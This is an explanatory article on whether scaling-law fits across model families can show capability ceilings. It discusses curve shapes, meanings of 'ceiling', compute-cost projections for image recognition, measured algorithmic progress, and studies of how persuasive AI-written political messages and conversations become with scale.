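# Whether scaling-law fits across different model families support claims about capability ceilings

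## Scaling fits, model families and the meanings of "ceiling"

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, that relate an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on or the computing power used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plan by training some small models, fitting a curve to their results and using it to predict how a much larger model should perform. Researchers and commentators also fit a single curve to scores for models from many companies and extend it. Some conclude from it that a capability is close to its limit, while others think the chart doesn't support that conclusion. They disagree partly about statistics and partly about the word "ceiling", which people use for at least five different things.

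### Loss, score and compute

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a stretch of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave probability 1 to every right token would have a loss of zero. A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that a model gets right. Lower loss tends to go with higher scores, but the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in score. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize that scaling laws strictly describe only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what it can do.

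The other axis shows some measure of resources. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used three: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training tokens D, and the *training compute* C, which is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. For the usual kind of language model, C is roughly 6ND, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations.

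### One family or several

A *model family*, as Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, define it, is a set of models that share an architecture and a source of training data and differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. The best-known law for a single family comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

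L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N and D are as above, and the other five numbers are estimated from the fit. The term A/N^a is the penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents a and b set how fast the two penalties shrink. E is the loss that remains as both penalties approach zero. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, which even an ideal predictor cannot eliminate because many sentences could continue in more than one way.

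They trained more than 400 models and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, although Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* warns that results built on these values may need revising. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, which is a real model called Chinchilla, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.08, a data penalty of 0.16 and a predicted loss of 1.94. On this formula, unlimited parameters and training text could remove only the 0.25 above E.

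Choshen and colleagues fitted over a thousand laws of this kind, using data from more than 40 model families, and found that all five constants often differ dramatically from one family to the next. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) conclude in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a prediction from one family's fit holds only for that family's way of scaling up.

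A *cross-family fit*, or pooled fit, is one curve fitted to models from several families. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) offers a typical example, relating a measure of how much a model can keep track of in its prompt to model size across 11 models from four families. The fitted capacity grows as N^0.82, where N is model size, so doubling the size multiplies capacity by about 1.8. Leaving out one family at a time gives exponents from 0.76 to 1.09, which correspond to multipliers from 1.7 to 2.1.

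Within a model family, it is fair to credit improvement to scale because little else changes. Across families, the data, architecture and post-training (whatever developers do to a model after the initial stage, such as teaching it to follow instructions) also change, and a chart with one horizontal axis doesn't account for these differences. Some researchers respond by replacing size with a capability score that all families share, as *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) does, but most charts used in discussions of ceilings plot size, compute or release date on that axis.

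### Three shapes, and which of them have a top

Whoever fits a curve has to pick its shape first. Three are common.

In a *power law*, the error falls as a fixed power of the resource, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as N^-0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and each halving of the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Returns diminish steeply, but under a pure power law the error still approaches zero, so there is no ceiling short of perfection. Kaplan and colleagues recognized that the formula must fail somewhere, since language has an entropy above zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fix this by adding a constant, E, so that only the loss above E follows the power law.

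The second shape is a *straight line in log compute*, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If a model with 10^24 operations scores 60 percent and each tenfold step adds 10 points, the line reaches 100 percent at 10^28 and 110 percent at 10^29. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the line must stop fitting them before 10^29, but it has no maximum and can't be used to predict where the fit will fail.

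A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use one for reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. In slightly different letters from theirs, the formula is

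score = S + (T − S)/(1 + (M/C)^k)

where S is the score at the start, T the level that the curve approaches but never passes, M the compute at which half of the gain has arrived, and k the steepness. Everything depends on how the analyst treats T. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) the curves of accuracy against model size have their ends pinned at 0 and 1, so the top is an assumption and the data have no say in it. Khatri and colleagues let the data choose T, anywhere up to 1. Only the free version can yield a limit short of full marks.

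A limit above zero error can therefore enter these formulas through either an added constant such as E or a sigmoid with a maximum below 100 percent. In both cases, the analyst chooses a formula that allows a limit before seeing where the data lead. That choice can make almost no difference to the quality of the fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the scores from two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same base model. Over the fitted range, the two curves were often almost identical, and both explained more than 99 percent of the variation on average. When the runs continued to nearly double the compute, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, which has no maximum, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off much as the sigmoid had predicted.

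### Five things called a ceiling

A benchmark's *test maximum* is the highest score it can register, whatever the ability of the system. If a benchmark scores models by the percentage of 500 programming tasks for which their programs pass an automatic check, and 20 of the checks mistakenly reject every program, including correct ones, the test maximum is 96 percent. Real tests can also have a maximum that is too low to measure a model's ability. In an early round of the measurements in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, the scale stopped at 24, and OPT-1.3B exceeded it. On a scale that went up to 64, the same model scored 38.1.

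Suppose forty models from eight developers take the coding test, and an analyst fits a sigmoid to their scores against training compute, leaving the upper limit as a free parameter. The curve flattens towards 81 percent. This *fitted asymptote* is only a property of the curve, even if it is quite stable. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its fitted asymptote shifted by just 1.1 percent when a random half of the data points was removed. The paper still treats the fit as a supplement to long training runs rather than a substitute for them, because nobody can observe a true asymptote.

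A *capability boundary* is a high percentile of the scores observed among models with a given training compute. For example, if 98 percent of models trained with about 10^24 operations score 62 percent or less, the boundary at 10^24 operations is 62 percent. The term comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the 98th percentile and estimates the boundary on a set of hard mathematics problems at 54 percent for 10^24 operations. The paper states that the attainable score could be higher than its estimate if few models in the sample use a better recipe.

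The *affordability limit* is the performance beyond which the required compute would cost too much. For example, the analyst's curve might imply that reaching 75 percent on the coding test would take a training run costing 50 billion dollars, which no company will pay. AI Snake Oil gives a precedent from hardware, where processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that further increases were too costly and mostly pointless.

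The last meaning is the *absolute limit*, a level that no system of the kind in question could pass with any resources or recipe. Nobody knows this limit for the coding test, but no score can exceed 96.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested a limit of this sort for the loss of Transformer models (the standard design for language models). Their trend for loss against compute, C^-0.050, seemed to need very little extra data as compute grew. But with so little data, their separate law for data allowed the loss to fall only as C^-0.03. The two curves had to cross, at around 10^24 operations and 10^12 tokens. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point of maximal performance, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in step with model size, or roughly as the square root of compute. They traced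 part of the difference to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run. With the faster data growth, the exponent in the data law becomes about -0.048, nearly matching the compute trend, so the curves cross only at far greater compute, and the apparent limit came largely from one way of dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

In the coding example, too, the five numbers can change separately. If someone repairs the twenty faulty checks, the test maximum rises to 100, but the models are no better at programming. If chips become ten times cheaper, the affordability limit rises, but the capability boundary at 10^24 operations stays the same. If a new post-training method raises that boundary from 62 to 74 percent, refitting the sigmoid moves its top from 81 to 90. If the faulty checks had stayed in place and the leading models had scored 96 percent for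 three generations, that would have been excellent evidence about the test maximum but no evidence about how well such systems could ever program. A single genuine score of 85 percent refutes any absolute limit below 85, but no number of scores below 81 can establish a limit at 81.

### What a ceiling claim has to name

"AI coding is topping out at about 80 percent" is too vague to test. A complete claim includes the measure, the resource, the recipes it covers and the time period.

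The choice of measure matters because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off however fast the systems improve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the research group METR devised its time horizon because, unlike accuracy, it has no upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

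Khatri and colleagues state that their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, where only the reinforcement-learning compute varies. A plateau as that compute grows does not rule out improvement by other means, and in their experiments a larger model reached a higher asymptote.

The same experiments show why a claim about a ceiling has to specify the training recipe. Because of rounding, the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained on them assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted asymptote on held-out mathematics problems from 0.52 to 0.61, so the lower figure was not a limit on the model itself.

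The period matters because training recipes keep changing. Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary for mathematics rose over time at the same compute, while most of their other boundaries stayed fairly steady.

A testable version of the slogan would be the much narrower claim that models trained with at most 10^25 operations, using post-training methods in public use by June 2026, will not score above 81 percent on this 500-task test before the end of 2027.

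People who argue about pooled fits fall roughly into three camps. The first thinks the fits reveal a limit, either because the curve is already flattening or because extending it further would cost more than anyone will pay. Ge and colleagues, who fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models from several developers, make a more cautious claim, that a plateau soon is at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. The second camp, whose view is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, thinks the fits support forecasts that hold as long as recipes stay roughly as they were in the data. The third thinks the fits cannot establish a ceiling at all, because the systems differ in too many ways besides scale and because, as AI Snake Oil says of trendlines in general, the line "contains no clue that it is about to plateau".

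## The view that scaling fits show where progress becomes unaffordable

A power law never levels off, so it implies a limit only when combined with a budget. Suppose that cutting the error by a factor r takes r^α times as much compute. If α is 9, halving the error takes 512 times as much compute, and a developer that can afford at most a hundredfold increase can cut its error only by a factor of about 1.7. The limit depends on α, how much anyone will spend, the price of an operation, and how fast better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed.

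Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argued that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies nearly all current AI, was heading for such a limit. Their data predate ChatGPT and come from tasks like labelling photographs and translating sentences, but the argument carries over easily to newer systems. They also gave enough numbers for readers to check how much each one matters.

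### A ninth-power law for image recognition

Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in text). Many of the papers did not report the computing power used, so the team relied on two rough measures. The first was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which mostly reflects the network's size. The second was the capacity of the training hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time.

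Image classification had the most data. The fit for ImageNet, a test in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, is a cross-family fit because it used operations per pass for 51 models from the published literature. On a plot of error against compute with both axes logarithmic, the slope was -0.11, so error fell by about 22 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. If performance is defined as one divided by the error rate, compute grows as roughly the ninth power of performance (1/0.11). The 95 percent interval for this exponent runs from 7 to 13.9. Compute explained 43 percent of the variance.

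They also had a theoretical reason to expect compute requirements to rise steeply. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than examples, so the parameters have to grow along with the data, and compute then rises at least as the square of the data. According to statistical theory, error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of the factor by which error is reduced.

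In a small simulation, Thompson and colleagues generated data that depended on only 10 of 1,000 possible variables. A model given only the 10 relevant variables needed 15 observations to reach a level of accuracy for which a model using all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, a penalty that discourages needless variables, reduced the 1,500 to 175 but saved much less computation. They argue that deep learning works because it doesn't need an expert to specify in advance which variables matter, and that it requires so much computation for the same reason.

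Two of their checks strengthen the case. Average models might misrepresent the best ones, so they also fitted a line to the lowest error rates at each level of compute, and the exponent rose to 11. The training-hardware measure gave exponents of about 14 for ImageNet and 7.7 for question answering. The exponents were around 50 for object detection, named-entity recognition and translation, because large increases in hardware had improved performance very little.

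### The projections

The best ImageNet model at the time had an error rate of 11.5 percent and had taken about 10^23 operations and around a million dollars to train. Under the power law, which Thompson and colleagues call the polynomial form, reaching 5 percent would take 10^28 operations and cost about 100 billion dollars on the hardware of the day.

The paper also fits an exponential form, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount, about 0.87, to one divided by the error rate. That quantity stood at 8.7 and would have to reach 20 for an error rate of 5 percent, which would take thirteen more tenfold increases and bring the requirement to 10^27 gigaflops. That would cost 10^19 dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. On the training-hardware data, the power law explained 45 percent of the variance and the exponential form 48 percent. Although the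 two forms fit about equally well, their cost estimates for the same target differ by a factor of 100 million. For an error rate of 1 percent, the power law gives 10^28 gigaflops and the exponential form 10^120.

Even if the power law holds, the compute required depends heavily on the exponent. Cutting error from 11.5 to 5 percent is a 2.3-fold improvement, and the table shows 2.3 raised to each candidate exponent. The last column uses an estimate by Thompson and colleagues that three years of better algorithms are worth a tenfold increase in compute.

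| Exponent | Basis | Extra compute for 5% error | Years for algorithms alone to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 28 times | 4 |
| 7 | low end of the interval | 340 times | 8 |
| 9 | central estimate, 51 models | 1,800 times | 10 |
| 14 | training hardware, 13 models | 116,000 times | 15 |

The published projection of a 100,000-fold increase matches the exponent of 14, so it appears to rest on the 13 models with hardware data. With the better-supported exponent of 9, reaching a 5 percent error rate would cost roughly 2 billion dollars instead of 100 billion. That is a lot to spend on image classification, but a large company could afford it.

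The exponents may also be too high, because errors in the compute figures flatten the fitted line and the exponent is one divided by the slope. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware measure is imprecise, since it depends on how efficiently each team ran its machines. With this much scatter, the exponent also depends on which variable the analyst treats as the outcome. They got the ninth power by regressing error on compute. Regressing compute on error would give an exponent of about 4 from the same 51 models, because the two slopes have to multiply to the 0.43 of variance explained. The ninth power is the better estimate if the compute figures are accurate and some models are better than others of their size, while the fourth is closer if the scatter comes mainly from bad compute figures. Probably both are true to some extent, which puts the extra compute needed for 5 percent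 error somewhere between about 26 and 1,800 times.

### Better algorithms in the same data

When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the ImageNet regression, the slope for compute stayed at -0.11 and the variance explained rose from 43 to 55 percent. At constant compute, the logarithm of the error fell by 0.04 a year, so the error fell by about 9 percent a year. From this, they estimate that three years of algorithmic improvement equal a tenfold increase in compute.

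At that rate, a 100,000-fold gap closes in fifteen years, by about 2035, with no added compute. That estimate is pessimistic because it combines the gap from the 13-model regression with the rate of improvement from the 51-model regression. If both come from the 51-model regression, the gap closes in nine or ten years.

Thompson and colleagues can fairly reply that their conclusion was conditional. They wrote that important milestones would be impossible "if current trajectories hold", and they didn't expect anyone to spend the projected sums. They made the projections to show how large an efficiency gain the field would need. They also doubted that their time trend applied at the leading edge. Better algorithms might reduce the computing power needed to match an old record without helping much to set a new one, and finding those algorithms might itself take more computing power.

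The condition is odd, however, because the current trajectory in 2020 included, by their own estimate, algorithms that improved tenfold every three years. The projections leave this out. They show what would happen if compute kept growing but everything else that had been improving stopped. They are useful as a measure of the efficiency gain required, but they can't support a ceiling on what deep learning will achieve without a separate reason to think that gain won't come.

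### Whether cost has become a constraint

The budget has grown a great deal. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to 40 billion dollars a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in 2023. This covers all of the company's computing, including serving customers, so it doesn't show that anyone would spend 100 billion on a single image classifier. But the threshold for a "prohibitive" cost has risen since 2020. Even so, a ninety-fold increase in spending reduces error only modestly under a steep power law. With an exponent of 9 it would take the ImageNet error from 11.5 to about 7 percent, and with an exponent of 14 to a little over 8.

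The compute needed for scaling has constrained developers, too. In 2025, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the publication Transformer, described how OpenAI stopped using roughly a hundred times as much compute for each GPT model as for the one before. Continuing that pattern for GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Josh You estimated that a run of this size would occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for answering users. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 because researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute.

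Thompson and colleagues predicted something close to this. They expected the expense to force the field towards methods that need less computation, and at OpenAI it seems to have done so. But the episode counts against treating an affordability limit as a ceiling on capability, because OpenAI ran into the limit and then got a better model by changing its methods.

### How fast algorithms have improved since

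Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, so a regression across all models can't easily separate the two effects. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by estimating the effect of compute only within model families. They use three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and measure how a general capability score rises with training compute when the training method stays the same. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 to the score. They also find that, among leading models from all developers, the score at constant compute rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 multiplications by e, so a year of better algorithms raised the score about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

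Sixfold a year is far faster than tenfold in three years. If that rate applied to ImageNet, a 100,000-fold gap would close in six and a half years and an 1,800-fold gap in about four. This is only an illustration, because the estimate is for language models and is very uncertain even for them. The yearly estimate is fivefold using the oldest LLaMA family, fourfold using LLaMA 2 and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. At fiftyfold a year, the 100,000-fold gap would close in three years, and with no gain it would never close.

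Ho and colleagues measured the gain among leading models, so their estimate bears on the worry that better algorithms help only developers who are catching up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that are worth more in larger training runs. In an invented example, a new architecture reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Such innovations help most at the leading edge, but the measured rate of progress comes from years in which compute was growing quickly, and a developer whose compute stood still would miss part of the gain. Calculations in which algorithms close the whole gap "with no added compute" are therefore too optimistic, by an amount that nobody has measured well. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for scale dependence and assumed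 the same rate at every scale.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a hundredth of what the 2020 ImageNet power law required for 5 percent error. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap shows that a compute requirement based on one period's methods can be a poor guide to another's. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if, as Thompson and colleagues suspected, finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing.

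Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which a chart of pretraining alone would not show. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. An analyst who used pretraining loss to predict capability would have expected almost the same score for all three.

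Pretraining hasn't stalled either. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A chart of loss against release date can't show how much of the decline came from higher spending and how much from better algorithms. Still, the decline became about seven times faster, whereas one would expect it to slow if rising costs were about to halt progress.

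### When the compute figures are too high

Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high. Developers mostly keep these numbers secret, so anyone who fits a curve across companies has to rely on outside estimates for many of the most capable systems. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate of the training compute for the Claude Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 high-end chips to about 25,000.

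Mistakes of this kind affect estimates of where progress becomes unaffordable because they make the returns to compute look worse than they are. Suppose that models trained with 10^24 operations score 50 percent on a test and a new model trained with 10^26 scores 70 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute has added 10 points, so on that trend a score of 80 percent should take 10^27 operations. If outsiders believe the new model used three times as much compute as it did, they will calculate a gain of only about 8 points per tenfold increase and extrapolate from a starting point that is too high. They will estimate that a score of 80 percent takes about 5.2 × 10^27 operations, which is about five times too many.

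## The view that diminishing returns show an approaching limit: political persuasion

Besides rising costs, another reason to expect a limit is that the curve already seems to be flattening, so more scale would bring almost no improvement at any price. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) concluded from such a curve that "there is an imminent ceiling on the persuasive returns to scaling" for short written political messages produced by language models. Several of them have since run much larger experiments on AI persuasion, which can be used to check that claim.

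### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

The team studied 22 open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and two closed models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, which were among the most capable at the time. Differences in post-training could have hidden the effect of size, so the team started from the base versions of the open models and fine-tuned each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They couldn't do this with the two closed models, which their developers had already post-trained.

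Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The team recruited 25,982 US adults online. About 75% read one AI message, about 5% read a message by a human writer, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of a message is the difference in average agreement between people who read it and people who read nothing.

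Hackenburg and colleagues combined the 720 effects using a random-effects meta-analysis, a regression that gives more weight to precise measurements and allows individual messages, models and issues to depart from the overall trend. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.87.

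### What a slope of 1.26 implies

Doubling a model's size adds 0.87 points (ln 2 ≈ 0.69), and a tenfold increase adds 2.9 points (ln 10 ≈ 2.30), with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. The gain from a tenfold increase is half of the average effect, so it is not negligible.

The fit is a straight line in the logarithm of model size, so it has no maximum. It looks flat at the right-hand end of a chart with a linear horizontal axis because an extra billion parameters adds 0.17 points to a model with 7 billion but only 0.004 points to one with 300 billion. Gaining ten more points would take a model about 2,800 times larger, which may well be unaffordable.

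The slope also varies by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A tenfold increase in size adds 4.9 points on an issue whose slope is one standard deviation above the average, and 0.9 points on an issue one standard deviation below.

Hackenburg and colleagues described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. They relied partly on direct comparisons. Claude-3-Opus, for example, was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The team assumed that Claude-3-Opus had 300 billion parameters, and at that size the slope predicts a gap of 4.7 points between the two models. The true curve may bend near the top, or the Qwen model may be unusually persuasive for its size. The comparison is also noisy. The design called for only about 350 readers for each of the smallest models, and if individual answers vary by about 30 points, the margin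 of error is more than three points either way.

### The argument from task completion

The fitted line has no upper limit, so it could not by itself show that a ceiling was near. The team acknowledged that they would first have to know why larger models are more persuasive. If the reason were richer detail or more emotional language, future models might take those qualities further.

The researchers therefore measured several features of the messages, including length, readability and the share of moral and emotional words. They also gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Of these features, only this "task completion" score predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and when the researchers adjusted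 for the score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The two leading models already scored 3 out of 3. So if size helps only by making messages coherent and relevant, making the best models larger would not make them more persuasive.

The task-completion score can explain why the weakest models failed, but it can't show whether a model that always completes the task would become more persuasive if it were larger. Any legible message that argues the right side gets the maximum score of 3, whether it is dull or brilliant, and the leading models had already reached that maximum. Similarly, a spelling test might predict very well which children learning to write can persuade their parents by letter. Professional speechwriters would all get full marks on the same test, even though some are far more persuasive than others.

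The statistics are weak here too. Size and task completion rise together, so a regression on 24 models can't separate them cleanly. An effect that is no longer significant may also still be well above zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody assigned sizes or scores at random, so an unmeasured quality could explain both. They advise readers to treat the inference cautiously.

### Curves with a top and without one

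The team softened the claim in the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the "imminent ceiling" with the possibility that "we may soon reach an effective ceiling", and dropped the phrase "scaling law" from the title. They also added a second argument, based on the shape of the curve.

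The researchers compared five formulas, and a log-logistic curve, which levels off, fit best. They then left out one model at a time and predicted its readers' average opinion from the rest. The typical error was 1.40 points for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the straight line in log size and 1.51 for a power law. These errors are close, but the curves diverge widely when extended to larger models. Going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters adds 1.25 points on the log-logistic curve and perhaps as many as 5 on the power law. The researchers note that a gap of that size can decide an election.

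The evidence for levelling off also depends heavily on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, the only models in the sample with more than 72 billion parameters. Outsiders have to guess their sizes. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the curves that level off fitted better still, as one would expect because the larger estimate moves the same two scores further right on the plot. The two models are also the only ones that didn't go through the common fine-tuning, so a flat stretch at the end could reflect how their developers trained them rather than their size. The team thought it unlikely that the developers had made the models less persuasive on purpose, since both wrote every message requested.

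The evidence that larger models are more persuasive is much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling. The finding held when each model family had its own constant, when the smallest model was removed, and when the closed models were assumed to have more than a trillion parameters. The team also added squared and cubed terms to the original regression, which would have allowed the line to bend, but neither significantly improved the predictions. This was a weak test because there were so few large models, but it does not support a ceiling.

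The journal version puts the ceiling at roughly 12 points for single messages from models not trained to persuade. The team wrote that the ceiling could be higher with such training, but a pilot study had given them little reason to expect much from post-training. In the pilot, three public fine-tuning datasets and Meta's own elaborate procedure had all produced about equally persuasive versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

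### What scale, post-training and prompting added in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) then tested conversations instead of single messages. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured scale by training compute this time. A tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.59 points across all the models, and by 1.83 among open models with identical fine-tuning. Among models that their developers had post-trained in various undisclosed ways, the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from -1.18 to 1.85. An analyst who looked only at those models could easily have concluded that scale had stopped helping.

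Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show why that conclusion would have been unsafe. The researchers believed the versions were equal in scale and differed only in post-training, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably several times larger.

The team also tested its own methods. They trained a "reward model" on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In a separate comparison, they told some chatbots to focus on facts and evidence, and others simply to be as persuasive as possible. The table converts each gain into the increase in compute that would produce it, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

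| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

The conversions are rough. The 160 could be anything from 44 to about 1,900 over the 95 percent interval for the slope. But even the low end is a large increase in compute, and the newer GPT-4o apparently needed no increase in scale.

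Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation might bring greater returns to scale than messages, but the slopes for conversation are per tenfold increase in compute, while the earlier slope for messages, 2.9 points, is per tenfold increase in parameters. If training data grows in proportion to model size, ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute, so the slope for messages becomes 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the amount of data stays fixed, it remains 2.9. The slopes for conversation, 1.59 and 1.83, lie between these two values, so they don't show that scale matters more in conversation.

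None of this contradicts the 2024 claim in its narrow form. The later experiments also included some single messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that those written by GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points, well below the supposed ceiling of 12. This is only weak support for the claim, because the country and the issues were different. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive than a single message from it.

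The new experiments weaken the argument from task completion more. Both versions of GPT-4o can surely write a legible argument for the assigned side, yet one was much more persuasive than the other. Something that the three-point score doesn't measure must therefore affect persuasion, at least in conversation. A likely factor is the number of checkable factual claims a model makes, which accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the new experiments. A 200-word message has room for only a few such claims, so the format may have caused part of the limit that the earlier study attributed to scale.

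### Newer models and other outcomes

In the same line of research, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved opinion by 12.9 points on average, against 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The corresponding figure for leading models a year earlier was 10.6, but the increase isn't evidence of gains from scale, because the issues were different and all the models in the new opinion studies were prompted to use facts and evidence, which had previously added 2.3 points. The experiment also didn't vary model size while holding the training recipe fixed, so it can't settle whether the gains from size are levelling off.

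The study tested directly how much volume matters. Without restrictions, the models wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human debater's replies, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points. This left the models level with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in effect.

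Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that making more claims increases every model's persuasiveness. In their American experiments, the same prompt to use facts raised the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17 to 20 percent, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11 percent. Conversations with more sources and statistics did not change opinions noticeably more than others. A pooled estimate of this prompt's effect therefore depends on which models are included, as does a pooled estimate of the effect of scale.

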